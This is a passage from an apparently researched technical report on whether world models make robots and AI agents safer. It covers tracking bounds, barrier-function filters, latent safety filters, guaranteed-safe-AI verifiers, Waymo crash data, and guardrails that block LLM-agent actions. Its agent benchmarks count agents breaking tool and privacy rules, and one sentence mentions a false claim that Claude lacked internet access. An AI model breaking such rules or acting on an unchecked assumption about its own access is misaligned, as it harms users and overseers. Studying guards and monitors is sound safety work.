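An upper level that represents the person can still miss a collision, because it predicts only where each macro-action ends. At 2 m/s, a 4 s macro-action moves the robot 8 m. A person standing halfway along the path is 4 m from both the start and the predicted end, so both states pass a guardrail that requires 0.5 m of clearance.

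The lower level then has to detect the danger. H-JEPA's level 1 has some of the information it needs, because it still represents the second dot. But the planner scores level 1's predictions in level 2's latent space, where the dot is harder to recover. A sequence of actions that hits the person could therefore score about as well as one that goes round them. LeCun's diagram has guardrails at the lower level too, but neither HWM nor H-JEPA has implemented any. Their planners minimise the distance to the goal or subgoal, apart from a small term in some H-JEPA tasks that keeps the two levels' actions consistent. A designer would have to add a guardrail that reads level 1's predictions before level 2's encoder discards information about the person.

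Even level 1 may fail to represent the person when the model is trained on varied real-world video. When Zhang and colleagues trained on recordings of robot arms in many different rooms, the model learned to represent the room, which never changes during a recording, and left out the moving arm. Planning with it failed completely. They fixed this by also training the model to infer the robot's action from the latent states before and after it. This task requires the model to represent the arm but not a bystander, whose position usually doesn't help identify the action. A designer could add a similar training task for people, such as predicting the distance to the nearest one, or could handle people with a separate laser scanner and the simple model of the growing disc.

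The lower level also has to plan far enough ahead. The warehouse robot needs 1.25 s to stop, and a planner that planned only 0.5 s ahead kept driving for too long. For most of an AntMaze run, H-JEPA's level 1 plans ten time steps ahead, and the agent carries out all ten before it observes again. A warehouse robot that worked this way would never check whether it could still stop at the end of its plan. Planning further ahead at the lower level would fix this but would reduce the saving in computation.

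If a robot can stop safely anywhere, the lower level may only need to predict somewhat further ahead than the robot's stopping time. That isn't enough if the upper level sends the robot somewhere it can't safely stop. Suppose the next subgoal is across a forklift lane that takes 3 s to cross, and the lower level predicts 2 s ahead. When the robot enters the lane, a forklift is 2.5 s away from its path, so the planner predicts no collision. Half a second later the planner does predict one, but the robot is already 1 m into the lane and would take another 1.5 m to stop, possibly right in front of the forklift. Before the robot enters the lane, the lower level has to predict as far as the next place where the robot can safely stop, and the upper level has to choose routes where such places are close enough together for the lower level to do this.

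## Can a plan made with a simplified model be guaranteed safe?

Control engineers can plan with a simple model and still guarantee that the robot won't hit an obstacle, as long as the model's error stays within a set margin. To set the margin, they work out beforehand how far the real machine can depart from any plan the model allows, and they keep every plan at least that far from every obstacle. The hierarchical planners of 2026 don't guarantee any limit on how far the robot may stray from the plan.

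### A chase between two models

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses two models of the same machine. The planning model is simple enough to search quickly. It might treat a drone as a point that can change direction instantly. The tracking model describes how the drone actually flies, including its tilt and the wind's force, but planning with it in real time would take too long.

Before the flight, a computer simulates a chase between the two models. The tracking model is steered to stay close to the planning model, which is steered to get away, while the wind always blows in the worst direction for tracking. The tracking-error bound is the largest distance that can open up between them. Real planners don't try to escape, so the real drone stays at least that close to its plan. The chase depends only on where one model is relative to the other, so the bound holds for every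 route and the computer has to find it only once.

A simple chase can be solved by hand. Suppose the warehouse robot has wheels that let it move sideways as well as forwards. The planning model assumes that it can move at up to 0.63 m/s along each axis and reverse instantly, but the real robot can change its speed by only 2 m/s every second. The point in the plan moves off at 0.63 m/s, and the robot eventually matches its speed but trails behind it. Then the point reverses. The robot takes 0.63 s to do the same, and in that time it shifts by 0.4 m relative to the point. If it was trailing by 0.2 m, it ends up 0.2 m off on the other side. Trailing more closely would make it overshoot further, so the bound on the gap is 0.2 m.

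In this example the bound is the square of the planned speed divided by the robot's acceleration. At the robot's usual speed of 2 m/s, it would be 2 m. If the planning model assumes a speed that the robot can't reach, there is no bound, because the point keeps getting farther from the robot. *FaSTrack* (2021), a later version of the paper, leaves open how to identify which pairs of models have a bound.

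During the flight, the method repeats these steps:

1. The drone senses nearby obstacles, and the software enlarges each one by the bound.
2. A planner finds a path for the simple model between the enlarged obstacles. Any planning method will do.
3. While the drone is well within the bound, any controller may steer it. When it gets close to the edge, a safety controller takes over and looks up the best response in a table computed from the chase.

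Herbert and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-rotor drone with ten state variables. The planning model used only three, for the drone's position, and moved at 0.5 m/s. Ten dimensions are far too many to compute on a grid, so the team split the chase into three smaller problems, one for each direction, with at most four dimensions each. With wind of up to 0.1 m/s, the bound was 0.81 m in each direction.

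The drone then crossed a space full of obstacles that it could sense only within 2 m. It stayed within the bound and hit nothing. Each cycle took about 25 ms on a desktop computer, and the drone needed a new command only every 100 ms. The bound also determines the sensing range the drone needs, which is twice the bound plus the length of one planning step, or a little over 1.62 m here.

The obstacles in this test didn't move. In a warehouse with people in it, an engineer would have to enlarge the obstacle representing each person by the tracking bound plus the distance that person could walk. The 2021 version adds two more pairs of models, also tested in simulation, and leaves errors in the drone's sensing to future work.

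### A doorway that is wide enough only for the better model

With a bound of 0.2 m, the 0.6 m wide robot needs a doorway of 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0 m. It must refuse a 0.9 m doorway, although driving through the middle would leave 0.15 m on each side. It might get through a hundred times in a row, but the calculation doesn't rule out that it will be 0.2 m off course in the doorway and hit the frame.

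A more precise planning model can get the robot through the doorway. Suppose the new model respects the robot's limited acceleration, so that the robot can follow its plans exactly apart from wheel slip and other small disturbances. Tube-based control can handle these disturbances by using a feedback controller to steer the robot back towards the planned path, which keeps it inside a tube around that path. If each correction removes half of the current error, and disturbances add at most 5 cm before the next one, a robot that starts on the path never strays more than 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1 m from it. The robot now needs a gap of only 0.8 m, so it can use the 0.9 m doorway.

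Both versions of the robot are safe, but the one with the coarse model has to take a longer route. The more precise model allows the shorter route but takes more computation, because the planner has to track speed as well as position. A designer could instead keep the coarse model and slow the robot to 0.45 m/s, where that model's bound also falls to 0.1 m.

The permission is valid only if the numbers used to derive it are accurate. If a spill on the floor lets disturbances reach 10 cm between corrections, the true bound is 0.2 m again, and a robot that still relies on 0.1 m may hit the door frame.

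### Safety filters and the barrier condition

A margin around obstacles restricts the whole plan, while a safety filter checks one action at a time. The most permissive filter uses the largest set of states from which the robot can always avoid unsafe states, and it intervenes only when the next action would take the robot out of that set. A filter can also use a smaller set, as long as some action always keeps the robot inside it, but then it intervenes more often than necessary.

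Suppose the robot is driving at speed v towards a pallet that is a distance g away. Ignoring the delay before the brakes engage, it needs v²/4 metres to stop, so the spare distance is

h = g − v²/4

The largest safe set consists of the states where h is zero or more. Engineers call h a control barrier function if some command always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets the spare distance shrink, but only in proportion to how much is left. With α = 1 per second, it can shrink at 2 m/s when 2 m are left and at 10 cm/s when 10 cm are left, so it never falls below zero.

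If a is the robot's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − va/2, and the condition becomes

a ≤ 2αh/v − 2

The table shows what this allows at 2 m/s with α = 1.

| Gap to the pallet | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 3 m | 1 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (half braking) |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

The planner can output any acceleration, and the filter applies the closest one that the limit allows. A larger α lets the robot get closer before it has to brake. Herbert and colleagues note that, for a large class of systems, a computer can enforce such a limit in real time once someone has found a suitable h.

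Finding a suitable h is the hard part. Using the gap itself, h = g, doesn't work, because the gap shrinks at speed v whatever the brakes do at that instant. When the robot is close and moving fast, no command satisfies the condition. The term v²/4, which predicts how far the robot travels while braking, solves this. The filter therefore has a world model compressed into one formula.

If no formula is available, the filter can simulate a backup controller. Before allowing an action, it predicts whether the robot would stop in time if it took that action for one step and then braked as hard as it could. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the robot starts braking immediately, a response the filter checked one step earlier. This method can be more restrictive than necessary because it considers only one backup. If that backup is braking, the filter will treat a state as too dangerous even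 if the robot could have steered round the pallet.

### Why the filter's model can be smaller

For a two-second plan, the warehouse robot's planner has 390,625 action sequences to choose from. The filter checks only one sequence, the proposed action followed by braking, and needs to predict only until the robot stops.

The filter can also assume the worst case, in which the load is as heavy as the robot can carry and the person ahead will walk straight towards it. But if the planner assumed the worst case for every aisle, the robot might never start moving.

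If the filter works, safety doesn't depend on the planner. The planner can be a large learned model that nobody fully understands, and its mistakes will waste time but not cause a collision. But this holds only for dangers in the filter's unsafe set, which may not include a blocked fire exit.

### Filters for spills and falling objects

Some dangers are easy to see but hard to write as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a filter for them from camera images:

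1. The team records a robot doing many things, some of them unsafe, and trains a world model to predict the next latent state, z′, from the current one, z, and an action.
2. People label the images in which the failure has already happened. From these, a network learns a function ℓ(z) that is negative in failed states and positive in others.
3. A second network learns the value V(z), by trying out actions inside the world model instead of on the robot.
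4. When the robot is working, the filter predicts the next latent state for each proposed action. If V is high enough there, the action goes ahead. Otherwise a safety policy takes over and selects the action that leads to the highest V.

Apart from a discount that helps training, the value is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

This is the lowest value ℓ will reach if the robot does its best from now on. It can be negative while the sweets are still in the bag, because the robot may already have pulled so hard that they will fall out whatever it does next.

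Nakamura and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. This problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid, so the team could measure the learned filters' errors. The filter that worked from images correctly judged 97.6% of states as safe or unsafe, compared with 98.0% for a learned filter given the car's true position. The image-based filter wrongly judged as safe about 1.4% of the states from which a crash was unavoidable. The team also started the car in 250 states from which the exact controller always avoids a crash. The image-based controller avoided a crash in 240 of these trials and the controller given the true position in 246, so some errors remained even with perfect sensing.

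In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over, so a rule about distances wouldn't have worked. The team compared the filter with a risk critic of the kind described earlier, which estimates the probability of a later failure. Both used the same world model. The table shows the results of 50 runs for each controller.

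| Controller | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The policy without a filter was trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over, but it learned to lift the green block even when this toppled a red one, which is the usual weakness of a soft constraint. In one recorded failure, the latent filter's value turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The labels alone would not have revealed the failure until step 28. Even with the filter, one run in five ended with a fallen block.

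The last test used a real arm and an open bag of Skittles. The training data consisted of 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. To get a consistently unsafe policy, the team used sealed bags to train it to lift the bag by its closed end. With open bags, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a policy that had learned to lift the bag properly, and it stopped a person steering the arm from pulling the bag up too sharply.

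### What a learned model can't guarantee

The Skittles filter still worked when the bag was a different colour or the table had a black cloth on it. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model had no data on how they move.

Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When the team trained the simulated car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. If the data had instead left out a danger, the filter would have let the car drive into it. The filter therefore needs examples of failures to learn from, as a risk critic does.

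The doorway calculation assumes stated limits on acceleration and wheel slip, which an engineer can check by measurement. Wang, Zhang and colleagues draw the same contrast between simulators. A physics-based simulator is valid under conditions that can be stated, while a learned one relies on its data and on the hope that the patterns in them carry over to new situations. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the label classifier and the value network can all be wrong. Its takeover threshold is a margin they chose by hand. Cao and Bansal's later filter copes better with unfamiliar conditions but has no formal guarantee either.

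Sharing a world model between the planner and the filter adds another risk. In the block test, the filter used the world model that had trained the policy it supervised. If that model wrongly predicts that a red block will stay upright when pushed, the policy may choose the push and the filter may approve it. A filter with its own model and sensors is less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

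### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal extends these methods from single machines to AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call it guaranteed safe AI. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. Their design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
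- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable; and
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

An output takes effect only after the verifier approves it. The AI system can remain a black box, like the planner behind a safety filter.

The case for such a guarantee is that testers can miss a failure, and a system may behave differently once people start using it. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

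They also explain why the world model should be separate. Without one, a verifier can prove only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs, for example that the robot brakes whenever the laser reads less than 4.4 m. Proving that the robot won't hit anybody requires a model that relates braking to collisions with people. An engineer could try to make the policy understandable instead, but that may be harder because a policy can be more complex than the world model. For example, a program that plays chess well is much more complex than the rules of chess.

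### How much of the world the model must cover

The model can be incomplete, but it must include every future effect that matters to the specification, preferably as a conservative abstraction, which allows everything the real world might do. The specification therefore determines how large the model must be.

If the warehouse specification is that a moving robot never touches a person, the model needs to include braking, walking speeds and little else. The proof then doesn't cover injuries from a carton that the robot shakes loose from a shelf. If the specification is that the robot never causes an injury, the model also has to include cartons, shelves, fire exits and anything else that could contribute to one. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. That specification would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does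 harm can depend on almost anything.

The ranking of world models is based on how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it. The warehouse examples in the table are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | A braking policy copied from human drivers |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A latent model like the one in the Skittles filter |
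| 2 | Learned causal models, which people test against known ones | A learned braking model that agrees with mechanics |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Braking equations and walking speeds, checked line by line |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | A braking limit derived from proven facts about tyres and floors |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | A proof that the software never sends a drive command while the stop button is pressed |

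Level 4 would need layers of description, as when physicists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. Each layer leaves out detail from the one below. If someone proves that each layer allows everything the layer below can do, a verifier can work with the top layer and ignore the atoms. Dalrymple and colleagues expect producing and checking such models to take an immense amount of computation. They add that even a perfect model of physics isn't enough, since whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone.

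One system can use strict models of its own machinery and looser models of the people around it. Some of these models can be learned. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction of it together, so that a verifier can reason about the abstraction and engineers can measure how far the abstraction departs from what the agent observes.

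### Is the world too complicated?

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complex or chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. They argue that a model can include uncertainty, for example about where toppling cartons will land, and that the verifier can take this uncertainty into account.

Their second answer is that an AI system dangerous enough to threaten humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. But causing harm can require much less prediction than ruling it out, which weakens this argument. A robot only has to predict that a hard push will bring down the cartons, while a verifier proving that nobody gets hurt has to cover every way they could fall. Humans may also be unable to audit a powerful system's own model.

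They also argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and probably the best reason to write such models. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and the proof doesn't show how likely that is. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, the risk that the model is wrong builds up over the steps of a plan, just as prediction errors do. If that risk is one in a million at each of the warehouse robot's 115,200 decisions in a shift, the proof is sure to hold in only 89% of shifts. To guarantee a failure rate of at most one in a million shifts, the risk at each decision would have to be about nine in a trillion.

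Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens, and a backup system that can bring the machine to a safe state when the two disagree. They also suggest approving a system for only a limited time and then verifying it again. The time limit makes each proof easier, but the total chance of an unnoticed error still grows with each approval.

### People, sensors and the definition of harm

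The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. Instead, the model can list a range of things people might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for all of them. The growing disc around a pedestrian already works this way.

A model can practically allow for everywhere a person might walk in the next second, because nobody can cross the warehouse in that time. This is much harder for a system that talks to people, who might do almost anything with its advice. If the model allows for every possible reaction, the verifier will reject nearly every useful answer. Leaving some reactions out requires a justification that the laws of physics can't provide.

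A proof also depends on the system's estimate of its current surroundings. If a scanner misses a person in an aisle, the verifier can correctly prove that the plan is safe for an empty aisle, even though the real one is occupied. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using sensors that detect tampering. They also suggest writing specifications for the whole machine, because its image recognition is hard to specify by itself. The runtime monitor helps when later observations contradict the mistaken estimate.

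Sometimes nothing contradicts a false assumption in time. The 2026 cybersecurity exercises included a false statement that Claude had no internet access. A verifier that accepted this statement could have proved that the exercises would not affect any outside company. To be useful in this case, the verifier would have had to check whether Claude could reach the internet.

Harm is also hard to define. An engineer can substitute something measurable, such as clearance in metres, but a capable planner may find harmful actions that still score well on the measure. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the system should do. They recommend starting with narrow specifications, such as requiring that a DNA synthesiser provably can't make certain pathogens.

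Producing the proofs may be the easiest part. AI systems can search for them, and a short program can check them, so nobody has to trust the system that found them. But the checker only confirms that the conclusion follows from the world model and the specification, so people still have to judge whether those are right.

### What happened to the British programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. It belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds high-risk research. The programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple and runs until the end of 2027. The plan was to show that AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only with verifiers of this kind.

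One part of the programme was about physical systems. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams were to develop safety guarantees for particular sectors. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that one of these teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how the chains operate.

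The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025, Dalrymple cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems to write models and proofs. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the cancelled part went to the programme's software tools.

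In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications in favour of cybersecurity, though the first-round projects could finish. Dalrymple became an adviser, and ARIA named Nora Ammann as his successor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on putting AI behind verifiers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with software that attackers can't easily break into. It is spending £22 million on eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices.

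ARIA's reasons for the two changes were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so neither change shows that the method fails for physical systems. But the new focus postpones the hardest question, whether anybody can write a trustworthy model of a place with people in it. Software is much easier to model, because the code specifies most of what a program will do. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood determined attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter.

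ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams developing languages for models that allow everything a real system might do, and for proofs that a controller is safe in such a model. Ammann expects that AI will make these proofs much easier to produce, and that people will then need to check the specifications and assumptions most carefully. As the tools improve, she wants to return to physical systems such as energy networks and medical devices. Some of these would combine a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, and the proof would cover all three together.

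## Do agents that predict outcomes cause less harm in tests?

Tests can measure the harm an agent actually does, including harm from dangers that a proof's specification leaves out. Few tests compare an agent that predicts outcomes with a similar one that doesn't. In the tests that come close to this comparison, most of the drop in harm comes from a limit on harmful behaviour, and prediction mainly helps the agent finish its task within that limit.

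### Robots in simulation

Safety-Gymnasium is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to targets, pushes a box or presses buttons. Touching an obstacle or entering a hazardous area adds to a score called the cost, which the software counts separately from the reward. A robot that never moves has a cost of zero because it starts in a safe place, so a low cost is informative only if the robot also earns a reward. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a world model, deals with this by counting a run as a success only if the robot completes the task without any collision cost.

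*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds a cost limit to DreamerV3, a method that learns a world model and trains a policy inside it. One version of SafeDreamer plans while it acts, using an adapted form of the cross-entropy method that V-JEPA 2 also uses. In each of six rounds, it predicts the rewards and costs of 500 15-step action sequences. If enough sequences have a predicted cost below the limit, it ranks those by predicted reward. Otherwise, it ranks all the sequences by predicted cost, lowest first.

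Another version uses the model only in training, so the finished policy acts without planning. The policy practises on imagined runs of 15 steps, and the training program raises the penalty on safety cost whenever the policy exceeds the limit. On five tasks with camera images, it earned about as much reward as an earlier method, LAMBDA, with 94.3% less safety cost.

That figure doesn't measure the value of a world model, because LAMBDA has one too, along with a cost limit. The comparison with DreamerV3 better shows the effect of the limit, since DreamerV3 has a similar world model but no limit. In FormulaOne, the robot must avoid barriers on a race track, and in Car-Racing, the cost rises by one at every step in which a wheel skids.

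| Task | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |

DreamerV3 has the kind of model that LeCun recommends for avoiding skids, but it skidded constantly because nothing in its objective penalised skidding. Adding a limit on skidding removed nearly all the skids and reduced the reward by less than 2%, except on the race track, where the reward fell by 21%.

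Only a comparison with methods that limit unsafe behavior without using a model can show the value of the model itself. Huang and colleagues ran that comparison on two tasks with simple sensor readings instead of images. The model-free methods reduced unsafe behavior but struggled to earn much reward, while SafeDreamer did better on both. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model-free methods' need for more data.

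The comparison may be unfair to the model-free methods, however, because Huang and colleagues gave them a cost limit of 2 per run instead of the usual 25. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) tested one of these methods, PPO-Lagrangian, at both limits. PPO-Lagrangian did far better with the limit of 25, and with the limit of 2 it had the worst reward and the worst safety of all the methods tested. The paper also found that model-free methods could learn two harder tasks with four-legged robots, on which SafeDreamer made no progress. But the paper introduces a competing method, so its authors had no particular reason to tune SafeDreamer well.

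In a driving test in Huang and colleagues' appendix, SafeDreamer reached its destination in all ten trials, with an average safety-violation score of 2.2 (lower is safer). A model-free method arrived 72% of the time and scored 14.1, but its only safeguard was a penalty included in the reward. SafeDreamer's better results could therefore come from its world model, its separate limit on violations, or both. SafeDreamer also trained and drove on the same road, so the test is weak evidence about its safety on unfamiliar roads.

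Two other results suggest that the model does matter. SafeDreamer's success at reducing safety violations varied greatly when Huang and colleagues changed the size of the latent state or how strongly training rewarded the model for reconstructing its observations. They conclude that a model must predict the safety-related parts of the state accurately. They also tested a planner that used the simulator itself as its model, so its predictions were exact. It did worse than learned prediction combined with a critic that estimates later violations. It had trouble staying safe among moving obstacles because it looked only 15 steps ahead and had no such critic. It also tried only 150 action sequences per round because each took so long to simulate.

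### Cars on public roads

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has by far the most mileage of any source here. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how its cars use prediction. One network combines the camera, laser and radar data, and another interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A third component uses their output to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car. A separate onboard software layer then checks each path, much as a safety filter does.

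Waymo also uses world models in a simulator, where its driving software practises and a program called the Critic grades it. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a new generator of simulated scenes, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces matching camera and laser data. Engineers can use it to create events the cars have rarely met, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. They can also replay a recorded drive with a different action to check, for example, whether a car that gave way could safely have gone first.

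By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
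|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a rear-end collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Chance alone can't explain the difference, even though three serious crashes is a small number. If the true average over this distance were nine, the reduction would still be about 85%.

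The human figures come from police reports, and Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that people don't report 32% of crashes with any injury. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%, so the main result doesn't depend on it. The location adjustment doesn't account for the time of day, and Waymo acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists. Analysts cited in Quartz (2026) point out another limit: the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

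The figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash much less than people do on those roads. But we can't tell from them how much of this is due to a world model, because human drivers also predict what others will do, and Waymo's cars differ from them in many other ways. A Waymo car has laser and radar sensors, a checking layer and practice in simulation, and it never gets drunk or looks at a phone. The human average also includes older cars with fewer safety features.

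The pattern across crash types doesn't show whether prediction makes Waymo's cars safer either. Among crashes between vehicles, the reduction is largest at intersections, where drivers have to judge what others are about to do, and smallest for rear-end collisions, which can happen to a car that is standing still. Prediction could explain this difference, but a car that never runs a red light and sees in every direction would also have fewer crashes at intersections. The new scene generator can't explain much of the reduction, because the cars had already driven nearly 200 million miles when Waymo announced it.

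Waymo could get better evidence on whether prediction reduces harm by switching off the prediction of other road users and running the rest of the software in simulation, since doing this on a public road would be irresponsible. But the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from Waymo's Foundation Model. If that model is wrong about how pedestrians behave, the simulated pedestrians could be wrong in the same way, and the test would make the predictions look better than they are.

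### Software agents that check before they act

Researchers can switch prediction on and off much more easily in software. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave the same language-model agents the same tasks under three conditions:

- The agent acts without any added prediction.
- The agent may ask a world model what a proposed action would lead to, and is free to ignore the answer.
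- A guard gets a prediction for each proposed action that is subject to checking, blocks the action if the predicted risk is too high, and asks the agent to revise it.

In the main tests, the language model that drives the agent is also the world model. One set of tasks, HarnessAudit, consists of digital workflows with rules about which tools, files and information the agent may use. For example, an agent might have to publish a report whose draft still contains private details. The table shows how well the agents kept to the rules and how much of their tasks they completed, both scored from 0 to 100.

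| Agent | Rules: no prediction | Rules: optional | Rules: enforced | Completion: no prediction | Completion: enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional predictions made almost no difference on average. The enforced check raised every agent's score for keeping to the rules, by 6.7 points on average, and lowered completion by 3.6 points. Zhao and colleagues don't count how many useful actions the check blocked, so the drop in completion is the closest measure. The check also used 6.3 times as many tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes.

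On simulated household tasks, the enforced check used 3.2 times as many tokens and helped less. Gemini safely completed 33% of tasks, up from 20%, but the other three agents' rates fell by 0.6 to 7.1 points. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. When predictions were optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for one, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower than without the option. Either its results vary that much from run to run, or just mentioning the option in its instructions made it less careful.

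Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the predictions mattered. They kept the guard in place for the Qwen agent on the digital tasks and changed what it received.

| What the guard received | Rules | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The world model's predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text in place of the predictions | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Predictions turned into their opposite | 90.1 | 13.7 |
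| The real result of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent followed the rules best when the model's predictions were reversed, but it also completed very little work, which gave it few chances to break a rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a guard can make an agent safer even if the agent doesn't properly use the content of the predictions. That is right, but with accurate predictions the agent completed six times as much work as with reversed ones and followed the rules nearly as well.

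More surprisingly, trying each action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, helped no more than the model's guesses, even though the sandbox shows exactly what the action does. One reason is that it shows only the immediate result, and some agents went on to break rules in later steps. Catching those violations would require predicting further ahead, which the models did poorly. When Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded sessions, several missed many more of the risky actions beyond the first step, even where their overall accuracy stayed high. A model can miss them and still score well because most actions are harmless. If 5 actions in 100 are risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time.

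*SafePred* (2026) reports results more favourable to prediction. Its guard predicts the immediate and later consequences of a computer-using agent's actions, and the agent can change a single step or its whole plan in response. The comparison includes reactive guards, which judge an action without predicting its consequences. The table shows the percentage of tasks in OS-Harm, a computer-use test, in which the agent followed the safety policy and the percentage it completed.

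| Guard | Delayed risks: followed policy | Completed | Immediate risks: followed policy | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 22.7 | 82.1 | 21.4 |
| Generic defence | 100 | 2.3 | 91.1 | 26.8 |
| Checking each rule in turn | 93.2 | 18.2 | 91.1 | 16.1 |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.2 | 6.8 | 92.9 | 37.5 |
| SafePred | 100 | 35.0 | 98.2 | 42.9 |

The generic defence and SafePred both prevented every violation in tasks with delayed risks, where looking ahead should help most. But the agent completed only 2.3% of these tasks with the generic defence, compared with 35% with SafePred. The safety differences are also based on few cases. Nearly all the percentages are consistent with 44 tasks with delayed risks and 56 with immediate ones. If those counts are right, SafePred prevented all three violations in the delayed-risk tasks and nine of the ten in the immediate-risk tasks, while the best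 reactive guard prevented six of those ten.

SafePred also helps the agent replan, so some of the extra completed tasks may come from that help rather than from the predictions. Another SafePred experiment provides better evidence that the predictor matters. Training a small language model to be the predictor, using a stronger model's predictions, made the agent follow the policy significantly more often, about as often as with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 as the predictor.

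Zhao and colleagues based their prediction method on SafePred's but found smaller and less consistent benefits. Their agents were more capable than SafePred's and completed over 80% of the digital work without a guard, so adding one could improve their completion rate less. Both studies count broken rules in test environments and don't measure harm to people.

### Evidence that stops at the model

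Wang, Zhang and colleagues sort the results in their survey by how far they reach towards actual harm. For the warehouse robot, the four levels would look like this:

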